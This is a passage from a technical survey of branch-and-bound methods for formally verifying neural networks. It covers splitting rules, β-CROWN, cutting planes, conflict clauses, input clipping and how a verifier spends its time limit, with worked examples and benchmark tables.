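Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, or controllers that read a handful of state variables. Li and colleagues' tutorial on control describes it as the way α,β-CROWN refines loose bounds in such problems. Splitting an input tightens the ranges in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron may not tighten those in earlier layers. Input splitting also never creates an empty subproblem, as neuron splitting can when it requires a combination of neuron states that no input produces.

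A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces. Neuron splitting lets the verifier start with the neurons that cause most of the error. Bunel and colleagues tried both approaches on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, using only properties that a MILP solver could settle within 100 seconds. With the same limit, their best input-splitting method solved some of these properties but far fewer than the MILP solver, while their best neuron-splitting method did better than the solver.

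Input splitting can do poorly even when a network has few inputs. The same authors built a set of small networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of each layer are strongly correlated. On these networks, input splitting did worst of all the methods and MILP did best.

The verifier must choose where to make either kind of split. The simplest rule for inputs is to halve the longest side. In the example, this takes at least nine nodes. After the first cut in $x_1$, the longest side of the right half is $x_2$, and halving it gives bounds of exactly 0, which do not prove $f > 0$. A rule called BaBSB, also from Bunel and colleagues, tries halving each dimension, quickly computes a bound on each half, and picks the dimension whose worse half has the highest bound. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, it used roughly a tenth as many nodes as the longest-side rule.

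BaBSB needs two bounds per dimension for every decision, which makes 10 for ACAS Xu and 6,144 for the photograph. Its score can also miss useful differences. At the root of the example, the worse half has a bound of $-0.17$ for either dimension, so the score is a tie, although only a cut in $x_1$ finishes one of the halves. (Scoring by the better half, which Bunel and colleagues mention as an alternative, would pick $x_1$.)

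Some rules save computation by reusing results from the bounding step. One rule in α,β-CROWN uses the final linear bound to choose which side to cut. In the example, this bound is $0.5 - x_1$, which does not contain $x_2$, so cutting $x_1$ is the obvious choice. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule to halving the longest side, but warn that it does not always help. Earlier tools scored each side by multiplying its length by an upper limit on how steeply the output can change in that direction. Rubies-Royo and colleagues object that this limit may be very loose, or hold only in a tiny corner of the box. They instead use shadow prices, which an LP solver returns along with its solution and which measure how much each neuron's range would shrink if a side of the box moved inwards. On ACAS Xu, this considerably reduced both the number of splits and the running time.

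### Choosing a neuron: BaBSR and FSB

Strong branching, a thorough method from integer programming, chooses a split by trying every candidate, bounding both children of each, and keeping the best. On a CIFAR-10 network with 6,756 ReLUs, each decision could require computing up to 13,512 bounds. Practical rules for choosing which neuron to split approximate strong branching with much less computation.

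BaBSR, the method of Bunel and colleagues that the previous section compared with α-CROWN, scores every neuron with a single backward pass. Let $v$ be a neuron's coefficient in that pass, $b$ its bias (the constant in its weighted sum) and $[l, u]$ its range. Write $r = u/(u - l)$ for the slope of the triangle's upper side and $h = -ul/(u - l)$ for its height at zero. The score is

$$s = \Big|\min\big(-r v b,\; (1 - r) v b\big) + h \max(-v, 0)\Big|.$$

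The first term accounts for the change in the neuron's slope, which goes from $r$ to 0 on the off side and from $r$ to 1 on the on side. It uses the less favourable of the two cases. The second term is the error that the upper line introduces, weighted by the neuron's effect on the output. Splitting the neuron removes this error.

The formula ignores how the new slope affects earlier layers, so one pass is enough for all the neurons. In the example $v = -1$, $b = 0$ and $h = 1$, so both neurons score 1. Splitting on the first neuron raises the bound by 1 on the off side, from $-0.5$ to 0.5. On the on side the bound does not rise, because the steeper slope makes the result depend more strongly on the inputs, which cancels the gain.

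Such rough estimates were still enough to make neuron splitting practical on images. With a 100-second limit, the older tools Planet, Reluplex and Neurify timed out on all of the digit classifier's easier properties, as did a method that computed the tightest bounds available but split on the first unstable neuron it found. With a one-hour limit, BaBSR clearly beat MILP on the full set of properties. On a smaller version of the network, its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and MILP narrowly won on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the scores become unreliable after many splits. The smaller network's LPs were much faster to solve, so the search went deep enough for this to matter.

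Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses the quickly computed scores only to shortlist neurons. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) first modify BaBSR's score to favour neurons whose split helps both children. They then take at most two candidates from each layer, one with the highest modified score and one with the highest value of $h\max(-v, 0)$ alone. For each candidate, they compute quick bounds on both children with CROWN and a similar method, and keep the better result. FSB splits on the candidate whose worse child has the highest bound. The network with 6,756 ReLUs has five hidden layers, so FSB needs at most 20 quick bounds per decision.

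De Palma and colleagues, who allowed one hour per property, report that FSB significantly improves on BaBSR's rule. It performs about as well as a neural network trained to imitate strong branching, but needs no training. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a version of FSB with a short candidate list is now the default in α,β-CROWN.

### Looking further ahead

FSB looks one split ahead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the simplest case of a general procedure that simulates several splits in a row before choosing one. Its verifier looks two splits ahead in the first five levels of the tree, where a bad choice affects everything below it, and then returns to its usual rule.

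They built lookahead into two verifiers. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, it tries 10 candidates and counts how many other neurons each split makes stable. If one side fixes $a$ neurons and the other fixes $b$, the score is $ab/(a + b + 1)$. A split that fixes five on each side scores about 2.3, and one that fixes nine and one scores about 0.8. In α,β-CROWN it tries 15 candidates and scores them by how much the bounds improve. Two levels of simulated splits give six subproblems per candidate, so a decision there can require 90 rounds of bounding. (The simulations can also yield facts about other neurons, which Marabou keeps as lemmas.)

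The largest gain the paper reports, 57% more solved instances, comes from Marabou on NAP, a benchmark whose properties concern patterns of neuron activity. With a 30-minute limit, Marabou solved 30 of 235 instances using BaBSR's rule and 47 with lookahead added. Those 47 took an average of 3.7 seconds each, or about three minutes in total, so a three-minute limit per instance would have given the same count. The effect was smaller on the other benchmarks. On a set of networks from computer systems, lookahead raised the count from 82 to 94 of 120 when Marabou used its own default rule, and left it at 80 with BaBSR's. On three larger digit classifiers, the count changed by at most six in 500, and in two cases it fell slightly.

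In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved at most one more instance than FSB on any benchmark, with time limits between 200 and 450 seconds. On the properties that needed a search to prove, it saved an average of 15 to 24% of the time, depending on the benchmark. One would expect a smaller gain than in Marabou, because FSB already simulates one split and Marabou's standard rules simulate none.

Whether lookahead saves time depends on the size of the search. On one easy instance, it increased Marabou's time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. On a hard one, lookahead took 7 seconds but reduced the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

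### Using the failed bound as a guide

If the real network behaves correctly at the input where the relaxation reaches its negative lower bound, that input is a spurious counterexample, and the relaxation must be too loose there. In their paper on counterexample-guided branching, Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose the next split. They run it through the relaxation and measure, for each neuron, how far the upper line lies above the true ReLU output. They then multiply this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient $v$ to get the neuron's score.

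Neurons with a positive coefficient score zero because the backward pass uses their lower lines, which α-CROWN can already improve by adjusting the slopes. Only a split can change the upper line. When Li and colleagues also counted the error of the lower lines, the average number of branches for one CIFAR-10 network rose from 578 to 43,855, over the instances that both versions solved.

In the two-neuron example, the bound $0.5 - x_1$ is lowest wherever $x_1 = 1$, and the formula selects the corner $(1, -1)$. There the first neuron receives 0, for which the ReLU outputs 0 but the upper line allows 1, so the gap is 1. The second neuron receives 2, where the line and the ReLU agree, so its gap is 0. The rule therefore selects the first neuron, although either choice is equally good here because the network is symmetric.

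Li and colleagues motivate the method with two neurons, one with range $[-2, 18]$ and the other with range $[-4, 4]$. At the spurious counterexample, the wide neuron has a gap of 1 and the narrow one a gap of 2, so a rule based on width would pick the wrong neuron. The example is a weaker argument against BaBSR, which does not use width. With equal weights and zero biases, BaBSR would also pick the narrow neuron, because its triangle height is 2 and the wide neuron's is 1.8.

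The new score adds almost no computation per decision because the bounding step has already computed the coefficients and the point. Li and colleagues tested it inside α,β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks and one digit classifier. The table shows the mean number of branches, the mean time and the share of instances that timed out.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
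| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s; 0% | 8; 7.1 s; 0% | 6; 10.3 s; 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s; 3% | 52,884; 30.9 s; 4% | 19,768; 19.6 s; 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s; 5% | 48,757; 29.4 s; 4% | 34,936; 26.1 s; 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s; 1% | 996; 9.6 s; 1% | 651; 8.4 s; 1% |

A few hard instances dominate these means. BaBSR's median on the Deep network was a single branch. On the Wide network, counterexample-guided branching had a higher mean than BaBSR but needed no more branches on 83% of instances. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks. Computing extra bounds made it slower on the Deep network, where there was little to search, but it had the fewest timeouts on the Wide and Base networks. Counterexample-guided branching takes little computation and often improves on BaBSR, but these results give no reason to expect it to settle more instances than FSB.

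### The order of exploration

The verifier must also choose which open subproblem to take next. Bunel and colleagues take the one with the lowest bound. De Palma and colleagues do the same in batches, sending the 100 to 1,600 subproblems with the lowest bounds to the GPU together.

The order in which the verifier explores subproblems should make little difference to a proof. The verifier has to finish every branch, and if the choice of neuron to split depends only on the subproblem, the tree is the same in any order. If the time limit arrives before every branch is finished, the property remains unproved. If the property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, and a good order may reach it after exploring a small fraction of the tree.

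Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, designed their tool ABONN around this difference. It prefers subproblems that are deep in the tree and have very negative bounds. A bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be the relaxation's fault, so a real violation is more likely. The preference for subproblem $P$ is

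$$\lambda \frac{\text{depth}(P)}{K} + (1 - \lambda)\frac{\text{bound}(P)}{\text{lowest bound}},$$

where $K$ is the number of ReLUs and $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. As in Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, the tool adds a bonus for branches that it has rarely visited, in case the estimate is wrong.

With a 1,000-second limit on an eight-core processor, ABONN solved 106 of 115 problems on one CIFAR-10 network, while the same verifier with breadth-first order solved 27. On two digit classifiers, ABONN solved two or three fewer problems than the breadth-first version. On one of these classifiers, Fukuda and colleagues found that ABONN was faster on false properties and about as fast on true ones. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, it was also faster on true properties, which they did not expect. They suspect that ABONN's search order led the neuron-choosing rule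 to better splits, which would mean the two searches built different trees.

A fixed preference can also misdirect the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) makes this criticism of ABONN and presents Oliva, a tool with a randomized version that can explore the tree differently on a second attempt. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, again with 1,000 seconds each. Oliva refuted 44 properties and proved 284, while α,β-CROWN refuted 7 and proved 364. The tools differ in more than their order of exploration, so the order cannot explain the whole gap. The ranking also depends on what is counted, since Oliva found six times as many counterexamples but had a lower verification rate, which counts only proofs (57% against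 73%). Many verifiers also run an attack such as PGD before the search starts, so the order matters only for the counterexamples that the attack misses.

Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, speeds up proofs by skipping subproblems. Along any path from the root, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. An ordinary search computes the bound after every split, although only the last one on the path is needed for the proof. BMiner fixes several neurons at once to reach a deeper node directly. Its better version chooses the depth by extrapolating from bounds it has already computed. For example, if the root's bound is $-6$ and the bound after two splits is $-4$, it tries the node six splits down. If that node is deeper than necessary, BMiner moves back up the path to the first node with a positive bound. It must still handle the other side of each split along the path.

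The method relies on the bound rising steadily. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it optimizes the slopes afresh for each subproblem and can end up with a looser relaxation. Ren and colleagues found that the bound rarely fell from parent to child. It did so in at most 0.3% of steps on four of their five networks, and in 3.4% on the fifth.

The better version of BMiner took 17 to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, and proved 373 of the 500 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 364. In the worst case it took 17% longer, because it overshot and had to go back. A proof has to bound every leaf of the tree, and a binary tree with $m$ leaves has only $m - 1$ other nodes, so on a given tree skipping can avoid just under half of the bounds at best. The largest reduction in time that Ren and colleagues measured was 44.7%.

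## How information from splits tightens the bounds

A split restricts the inputs to the part of the box that puts the neuron in the chosen state. The plain backward pass replaces the ReLU with the correct line for that state but still minimizes over the whole box, including inputs that belong to the other side of the split.

Suppose a pass ends with the bound $f \ge x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ on the box $[-1, 1]^2$, in a subproblem whose split adds the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. The bound's minimum over the box is $-1.5$, at $(-1, -1)$, but that corner is outside the subproblem because $x_1 + x_2 = -2$ there. On inputs that satisfy the constraint, the bound is at least 0.5. A verifier that ignores the constraint will split this subproblem again, perhaps many times, although it already has enough information to discard it.

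An LP can include the restriction from a split as one more constraint, but solving LPs was slow. Bound propagation was fast, but until 2021 it did not account for the splits, so developers of verifiers had to choose between the two methods.

### β-CROWN: a multiplier for every split

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, brought the restriction into the backward pass. In the example, take any number $\beta \ge 0$ and subtract $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ from the bound. Within the subproblem $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the right-hand side:

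$$f \ge x_1 + x_2 + 0.5 - \beta(x_1 + x_2) = (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5.$$

This holds for every input in the subproblem, so minimizing the right-hand side over the whole box still gives a valid bound. The minimum is $0.5 - 2|1 - \beta|$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the old value, $-1.5$, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives 0.5, which settles the subproblem. Setting $\beta = 2$ gives $-1.5$ again, which is loose but still valid.

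In a deeper network, the pass applies the multipliers at each layer. Replacing the ReLUs of layer $i$ with lines gives a linear bound in their inputs $\hat{x}_i$. If a split has fixed neuron $j$ on, so that $\hat{x}_j \ge 0$, the pass subtracts $\beta_j$ from the coefficient of $\hat{x}_j$. If a split has fixed it off, so that $\hat{x}_j \le 0$, the pass adds $\beta_j$. It then substitutes the previous layer as before, which carries the effect of each multiplier down to the input. The code needs one more term per layer than CROWN's.

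The result is again a linear function of the input, $v^\top x + d$, but $v$ and $d$ now depend on the multipliers as well as on the slopes $\alpha$ that α-CROWN optimizes. For a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $a$, the verifier looks for

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1,\; \beta \ge 0} \; \Big( v^\top a + d - \varepsilon \sum_k |v_k| \Big).$$

β-CROWN optimizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together by gradient ascent, setting any multiplier that becomes negative back to zero. In the small example, the derivative at $\beta = 0$ is 2, so the first step moves $\beta$ in the right direction. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. As with α-CROWN, the bound is sound after any number of steps.

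A multiplier $\beta$ tightens the bound only if the input that minimizes the bound violates the multiplier's split constraint. In the two-neuron network of the previous sections, the minimizing input with the neuron on was $(1, 1)$, where $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, as the split requires. The best $\beta$ is therefore zero, and the search still takes five nodes.

The multipliers also expose contradictory splits. Suppose one neuron receives $x_1$ and is on, while another receives $x_1 + 0.5$ and is off. No input satisfies both conditions. If both multipliers equal $\beta$, the terms they add to the bound are

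$$-\beta x_1 + \beta(x_1 + 0.5) = 0.5\beta,$$

which grows without limit. A large enough $\beta$ makes any bound positive, and the verifier discards the subproblem. β-CROWN therefore does not need an LP solver to rule out impossible patterns, as plain CROWN does. In practice, 20 gradient steps may be too few to expose a contradiction. The verifier then does some unnecessary splitting but never reports a false proof.

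Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed neuron ranges, the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give exactly the value of the triangle LP with the split constraints included. The limit on single-neuron relaxations therefore still applies to the neurons not yet split.

### Batches in place of linear programs

β-CROWN needs no separate LP for each subproblem and, like α-CROWN, is well suited to a GPU. The subproblems of one search share the network's weights and differ only in their splits, ranges, slopes and multipliers. The verifier can therefore stack the coefficient vectors of many subproblems into one matrix and push them all through a layer with a single matrix product. On three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep, Wang and colleagues processed subproblems in batches of 1,024 on one consumer graphics card.

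Each property had a time limit of one hour. On the Base network, the LP-based BaBSR timed out on 36% of properties, Xu and colleagues' verifier (α-CROWN without the split constraints) on 17%, and β-CROWN with BaBSR's branching rule on 6%. The figures for the two older tools come from their own papers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap. A cleaner test ran β-CROWN's code with and without the multipliers, with a limit of three minutes. Adding the multipliers raised the share of images proved robust from 33% to 41.5% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 38.5% to 46.5% on a larger one, but made no difference on a third, where the share stayed at 46%.

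The same paper shows how much of the gain comes from the hardware. With the more careful FSB branching rule on the Base network, β-CROWN explored an average of 7,886 branches per property on a single CPU core and timed out on 4% of properties. On the GPU it explored 208,018, about 26 times as many, and timed out on 3%. The properties that finished took about 110 seconds each on the CPU core and about 10 on the GPU, assuming the published averages count each timeout as a full hour.

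β-CROWN is fast partly because it computes the range of every hidden neuron once, at the root, and afterwards updates only the ranges of the neurons it splits. A subproblem 20 splits deep therefore still uses triangles that fit the original box. Recomputing every range in every subproblem, with separate slopes and multipliers for each, would shrink the remaining triangles, but Wang and colleagues found it too slow.

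### Cutting planes

A multiplier can enforce any linear inequality that every violation must satisfy, not just the sign of one neuron's input. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut, in integer programming. GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, extends bound propagation to general cuts, which it can take from a MILP solver. BICCOS, from 2024, derives its cuts from subproblems the search has already finished. Both are now part of α,β-CROWN.

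Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, give the form of a BICCOS cut. Let $z_i$ be neuron $i$'s on/off variable from the MILP encoding, relaxed to any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation occurs when the neurons in a set $R_+$ are on and those in a set $R_-$ are off. The cut is

$$\sum_{i \in R_+} z_i - \sum_{i \in R_-} z_i \le |R_+| - 1.$$

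The inequality rules out only one on/off pattern of these neurons, the one the verifier has already settled. Real inputs may well produce that pattern, but none of them violates the property, so the verifier can exclude them when it looks for violations elsewhere.

The two-neuron network shows how this tightens a bound. Its margin is $2.5 - p - q$, and the root bound was $-0.5$. Suppose the verifier first proves the case in which both neurons are on. The cut for that case is $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$. The MILP encoding also requires $p \le 2z_1$ and $q \le 2z_2$, so

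$$p + q \le 2(z_1 + z_2) \le 2,$$

and the bound on everything else is 0.5. One cut has finished the proof, whereas the triangles alone could not rule out the combination of two half-on neurons.

The gain from a cut depends on how few splits it lists. Within one search tree, a cut that lists every split on the path to a finished subproblem is useless, because every other subproblem differs in at least one of those splits and so already satisfies the cut. To be useful, a cut must either leave out splits that the proof did not need or be applied to a new search. Finding cuts with few splits takes time, and each cut adds a multiplier to optimize.

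Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) compared β-CROWN with and without cuts in *Clip-and-Verify*. On the CIFAR-10 network with the 41.5% rate above, their own β-CROWN run verified 42% of images, while GCP-CROWN verified 47.5% and BICCOS 48%. The average time per verified image rose from 4 seconds to 10.5 with GCP-CROWN and 9 with BICCOS. This average includes only verified images, and the cuts added hard ones to it, so the rise does not mean that cuts slowed down the easy images. On two larger benchmarks, which use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images, BICCOS gained only 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

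### Conflict clauses

The same information can be written in purely logical form. If no violation has neuron 1 on and neuron 3 off, then every violation has neuron 1 off or neuron 3 on. Such a statement is called a clause, and a clause learned from a failed combination is a conflict clause. SAT solvers, programs that look for true/false assignments satisfying a list of clauses, can handle very large numbers of them. If a later subproblem turns neuron 1 on, the verifier uses the clause to fix neuron 3 on without a split. If neuron 3 is already off, the verifier discards the subproblem without computing a bound. A cut can tighten the bound while its neurons are still undecided, whereas a clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its neurons. However, checking a clause takes far less computation than computing a bound.

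NeuralSAT builds its search around such clauses, following the design of general-purpose logic solvers. A SAT component chooses on/off states, and a second component uses a relaxation of the network to test whether those states could still allow a violation. When they don't, the solver adds a clause that guides later choices. NeuralSAT can also write proofs for a separate program to check, which a later section discusses. Its developers stress that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. It came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

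Marabou also learns clauses. According to Davis and Wu, it searches for weights that combine the constraints of a failed subproblem into an explicit contradiction. In the earlier example of contradictory splits, adding the two constraints with equal weights gives $0.5 \le 0$. The clause can omit splits that don't contribute to the contradiction, which keeps it short.

A verifier can also reuse clauses in later runs. To find the largest radius at which an image is robust, for example, a user runs the verifier at one radius after another, and each run ordinarily starts from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, instead reuse clauses from an earlier query when the new query concerns the same network, its input region lies inside the earlier region, and every output that counts as a violation also counted as one before.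 Under these conditions, any combination of states that allowed no violation in the earlier query also allows none in the new one.

A verifier can therefore reuse clauses only when it moves to a smaller radius. Clauses from a run at radius 0.1 remain valid at 0.05, but the reverse may not hold because the larger radius allows new inputs. A binary search over the radius can reuse clauses from its earlier runs at larger radii, including runs that found a counterexample, since these may have settled many subproblems before finding it. Even a clause that lists every split on a path is useful here, because the new search starts at the root and may choose its splits in a different order.

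Elsaleh and colleagues built this into Marabou. After the bounding step at each node, a SAT solver checks the current states against the inherited clauses, then either rejects the node or returns further states that the clauses force. They tested it on finding robustness radii, on verification by repeated input splitting, and on finding a smallest set of input features that fixes a prediction. The largest speed-up was 1.9 times. A benchmark of unrelated properties would show no such gain because there would be no clauses to inherit.

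### Lemmas learned by lookahead

Conflict clauses become available only after the search has spent time on a subproblem. Davis and Wu instead pause the search to look for similar facts in advance. They use the simulated splits of lookahead branching to learn about the network rather than to choose the next split.

Their procedure takes each unstable neuron in turn and runs a quick bounding pass with it fixed on, then another with it fixed off. If a pass shows that no violation is possible in one state, the verifier can fix the neuron in the other state for the rest of the run. If a pass shows that one state forces another neuron on or off, the verifier records an implication. For example, let neuron A receive $x_1 + x_2$ and neuron B receive $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$. Fixing A on forces B on, so fixing B off forces A off.

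The two trial runs also tighten the ranges of other neurons. Suppose a neuron's range is $[-4, 4]$ at the root, $[-1, 3]$ with A on, and $[-2, 1]$ with A off. Every input puts A in one state or the other, so the range $[-2, 3]$ is valid without any split.

The implications form a graph, which a SAT solver can search at each node for a contradiction. The implications also shorten cuts. If a cut forbids A on, B on and C off together, and A on already forces B on, the verifier can drop B, leaving a shorter cut that applies to more subproblems. Davis and Wu show that if a chain of implications leads from the states in a cut to a contradiction, at most two of those states cause it, however long the cut was.

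The procedure requires two bounding passes for every unstable neuron, as many as strong branching needs for one decision. To limit the computation, the version in α,β-CROWN makes a single pass with the slopes it already has instead of optimizing them again. It repeats the procedure only when the search has permanently fixed more neurons and no temporary split is in force. Davis and Wu built the procedure into both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and report that it proved up to 34% more instances, though this best case is a poor guide to the typical gain.

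### Clipping the input box

All the methods so far still use β-CROWN's shortcut, and most hidden neurons keep the ranges they had at the root. Clip-and-Verify tightens those ranges with linear bounds that the verifier has already computed and would otherwise discard.

Some of these bounds concern the output. In the two-neuron network, the root pass gave $f \ge 0.5 - x_1$. The bound is too weak to prove the property on the whole box, but it does prove it wherever $x_1 < 0.5$. Any violation must have $x_1 \ge 0.5$, so the verifier can shrink the box to $[0.5, 1] \times [-1, 1]$. On this smaller box each neuron receives values between $-0.5$ and 2, the upper lines become $0.8(\hat{x} + 0.5)$, and the backward pass gives

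$$f \ge 2.5 - 0.8(2x_1 + 1) = 1.7 - 1.6x_1 \ge 0.1.$$

This completes the proof. It took two bounding passes and no splits, whereas both searches in the previous section needed five nodes.

Neuron splits also give useful bounds. The verifier has already bounded each neuron's input above and below by linear functions of the network's input. If a split turns a neuron on, its upper bound must be at least zero, which excludes part of the input box. If the split turns it off, its lower bound must be at most zero.

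Zhou and colleagues use these constraints in two ways. *Relaxed clipping* replaces the box with the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying a constraint. Take a constraint $g^\top x + h \le 0$ and a coordinate $x_i$ with $g_i > 0$. The verifier sets all the other coordinates to whichever ends make their terms smallest. If $m_i$ is the sum of those terms, then

$$x_i \le \frac{-h - m_i}{g_i}.$$

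If $g_i$ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. Computing these limits takes a few operations per coordinate and no solver. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the bounds from scratch could take 10 seconds.

One of the paper's examples has two neurons with inputs $x_1 - 7x_2 + 6$ and $5x_1 - x_2 - 7$, on the box $[-1, 2] \times [-2, 1]$. Setting the first neuron inactive adds the constraint $x_1 - 7x_2 + 6 \le 0$, which relaxed clipping uses to shrink the box to $[-1, 1] \times [5/7, 1]$. The second neuron's input ranged over $[-13, 5]$ on the original box, but on the smaller box it is at most about $-2.7$, so that neuron is now stably inactive and doesn't need its own split.

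A box only roughly fits a region with a slanted side, so *complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself and tightens the range of one neuron at a time. For the second neuron above, it gives an upper limit of exactly $-3$. The calculation is the same as in β-CROWN, with a multiplier on the constraint. With a single constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of the multiplier. Its maximum lies at zero or at a corner between pieces, so the verifier can find it exactly by sorting the corners, without gradient steps. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, which they stopped after ten iterations. The two were about equally accurate, but Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028.

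Complete clipping is fast, but it still has to solve a small problem for every neuron it tightens, in every subproblem. When there are many unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues therefore apply it only to the most important ones, which they choose using part of BaBSR's score.

### Subproblem counts and running time

Papers on branch and bound often measure progress by the number of subproblems. This count doesn't depend on hardware, but a subproblem that took a microsecond counts the same as one that took a second. Clip-and-Verify shows how far the count can diverge from the running time. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results on three benchmarks that they solve by input splitting: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), the ACAS Xu networks, and nn4sys (networks from computer systems). The times are totals over all proved instances, and the time per subproblem is the total divided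 by the count.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | None | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 µs | 40 |
| | Relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 s | 1.1 µs | 40 |
| | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 16 µs | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | None | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 µs | 138 |
| | Relaxed | 3.1 million | 151 s | 48 µs | 139 |
| | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 µs | 139 |
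| nn4sys | None | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs | 194 |
| | Relaxed | 2.7 million | 1,194 s | 444 µs | 194 |
| | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs | 194 |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it reduced the number of subproblems by 52% but increased the time by 80%, because each one took nearly four times as long. Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, but it was the fastest version only on lsnc. It was slightly slower than relaxed clipping on ACAS Xu and the slowest of the three versions on nn4sys.

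These differences barely change the verification rate. All three versions proved the same number of instances on lsnc and nn4sys, and clipping added one on ACAS Xu. A large change in speed may not change the rate if the affected instances would have finished within the time limit anyway.

Zhou and colleagues label the rows without clipping with a symbol they use elsewhere for results from the 2024 competition, so some of the difference in seconds between these rows and the others may come from hardware. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of clipping. On nn4sys, complete clipping took 2.4 times as long as relaxed clipping.

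On harder control problems, clipping saved much more time. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says that clipping can reduce both problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system settles down. The time savings on lsnc were smaller than that, but those on other tasks were larger. In their slides, Zhou and colleagues report that verifying a controller that balances a pole on a cart took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping.

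Clipping also helps with neuron splits, where the ranges of hidden neurons would otherwise stay as they were at the root. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with a limit of 100 seconds, adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved instances from 119 to 126 of 200, and adding it to BICCOS raised it from 121 to 131. Clipping and BICCOS therefore improve on β-CROWN in partly different ways. On a vision transformer, a type of image network not built from ReLUs alone, clipping removed nearly 45% of the subproblems and halved the average time, but raised the share of proved instances only from 59% to 61%.

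Clipping's effect on what a verifier can settle is clearest in two tasks about a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Zhou and colleagues allowed three days for each task, and α,β-CROWN finished neither without clipping. On the task with the smaller region of starting states, relaxed clipping needed about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. On the task with the larger region, relaxed clipping also ran out of time, while complete clipping finished in about 29 hours. With a one-day limit, only complete clipping would have produced a proof, and only on the smaller task.

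## How a run spends its time limit, and what more time buys

Bounding, splitting, cuts and clipping share one time limit. When a user gives α,β-CROWN 300 seconds for an instance, the search has only the time left after start-up, an attack and a first round of bounding, and many runs end before the search begins.

### From start-up to cutoff

The program first reads the network and the property from files and builds the graph of operations through which it will propagate bounds. This stage includes the start-up delay of about 5 seconds that LeCates and Wu's timings suggested. A user who checks a whole test set in one run has this delay only once, but the annual competition times every instance separately and so has to correct for it.

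The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the usual order of stages. The verifier first runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, and if one of them leads to a violation, the run ends with a refutation. Otherwise, the verifier bounds the whole box without splitting. If that bound is positive, the run ends with a proof. If not, the verifier starts branch and bound, reusing the ranges it computed for the hidden neurons. It keeps attacking the subproblems during this search, since a violation may be easier to find in a smaller region. If it reaches the time limit without a proof or a violation, it returns an inconclusive result.

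When a run times out, the lowest bound among its subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin over the whole box, as Wang and colleagues point out. If that bound is $-0.2$, the margin is at least $-0.2$ everywhere in the box. In a verification rate, the instance counts as undecided whatever the bound.

On small fully connected networks, the verifier can use the MILP encoding before the search to tighten the range of each hidden neuron, so that the search starts with smaller triangles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this "quite helpful" for such networks in *β-CROWN*, the code repository for their method, and supply ready-made settings for several digit classifiers. This optional stage can take up much of the time limit. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN for up to 600 seconds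 per instance, and on two small networks the refinement took the first 240.

Users can also skip a stage. In its documentation, MathWorks reproduces settings for the ACAS Xu networks that omit the initial bounding and start with the search, presumably because splitting works so well on networks with only five inputs.

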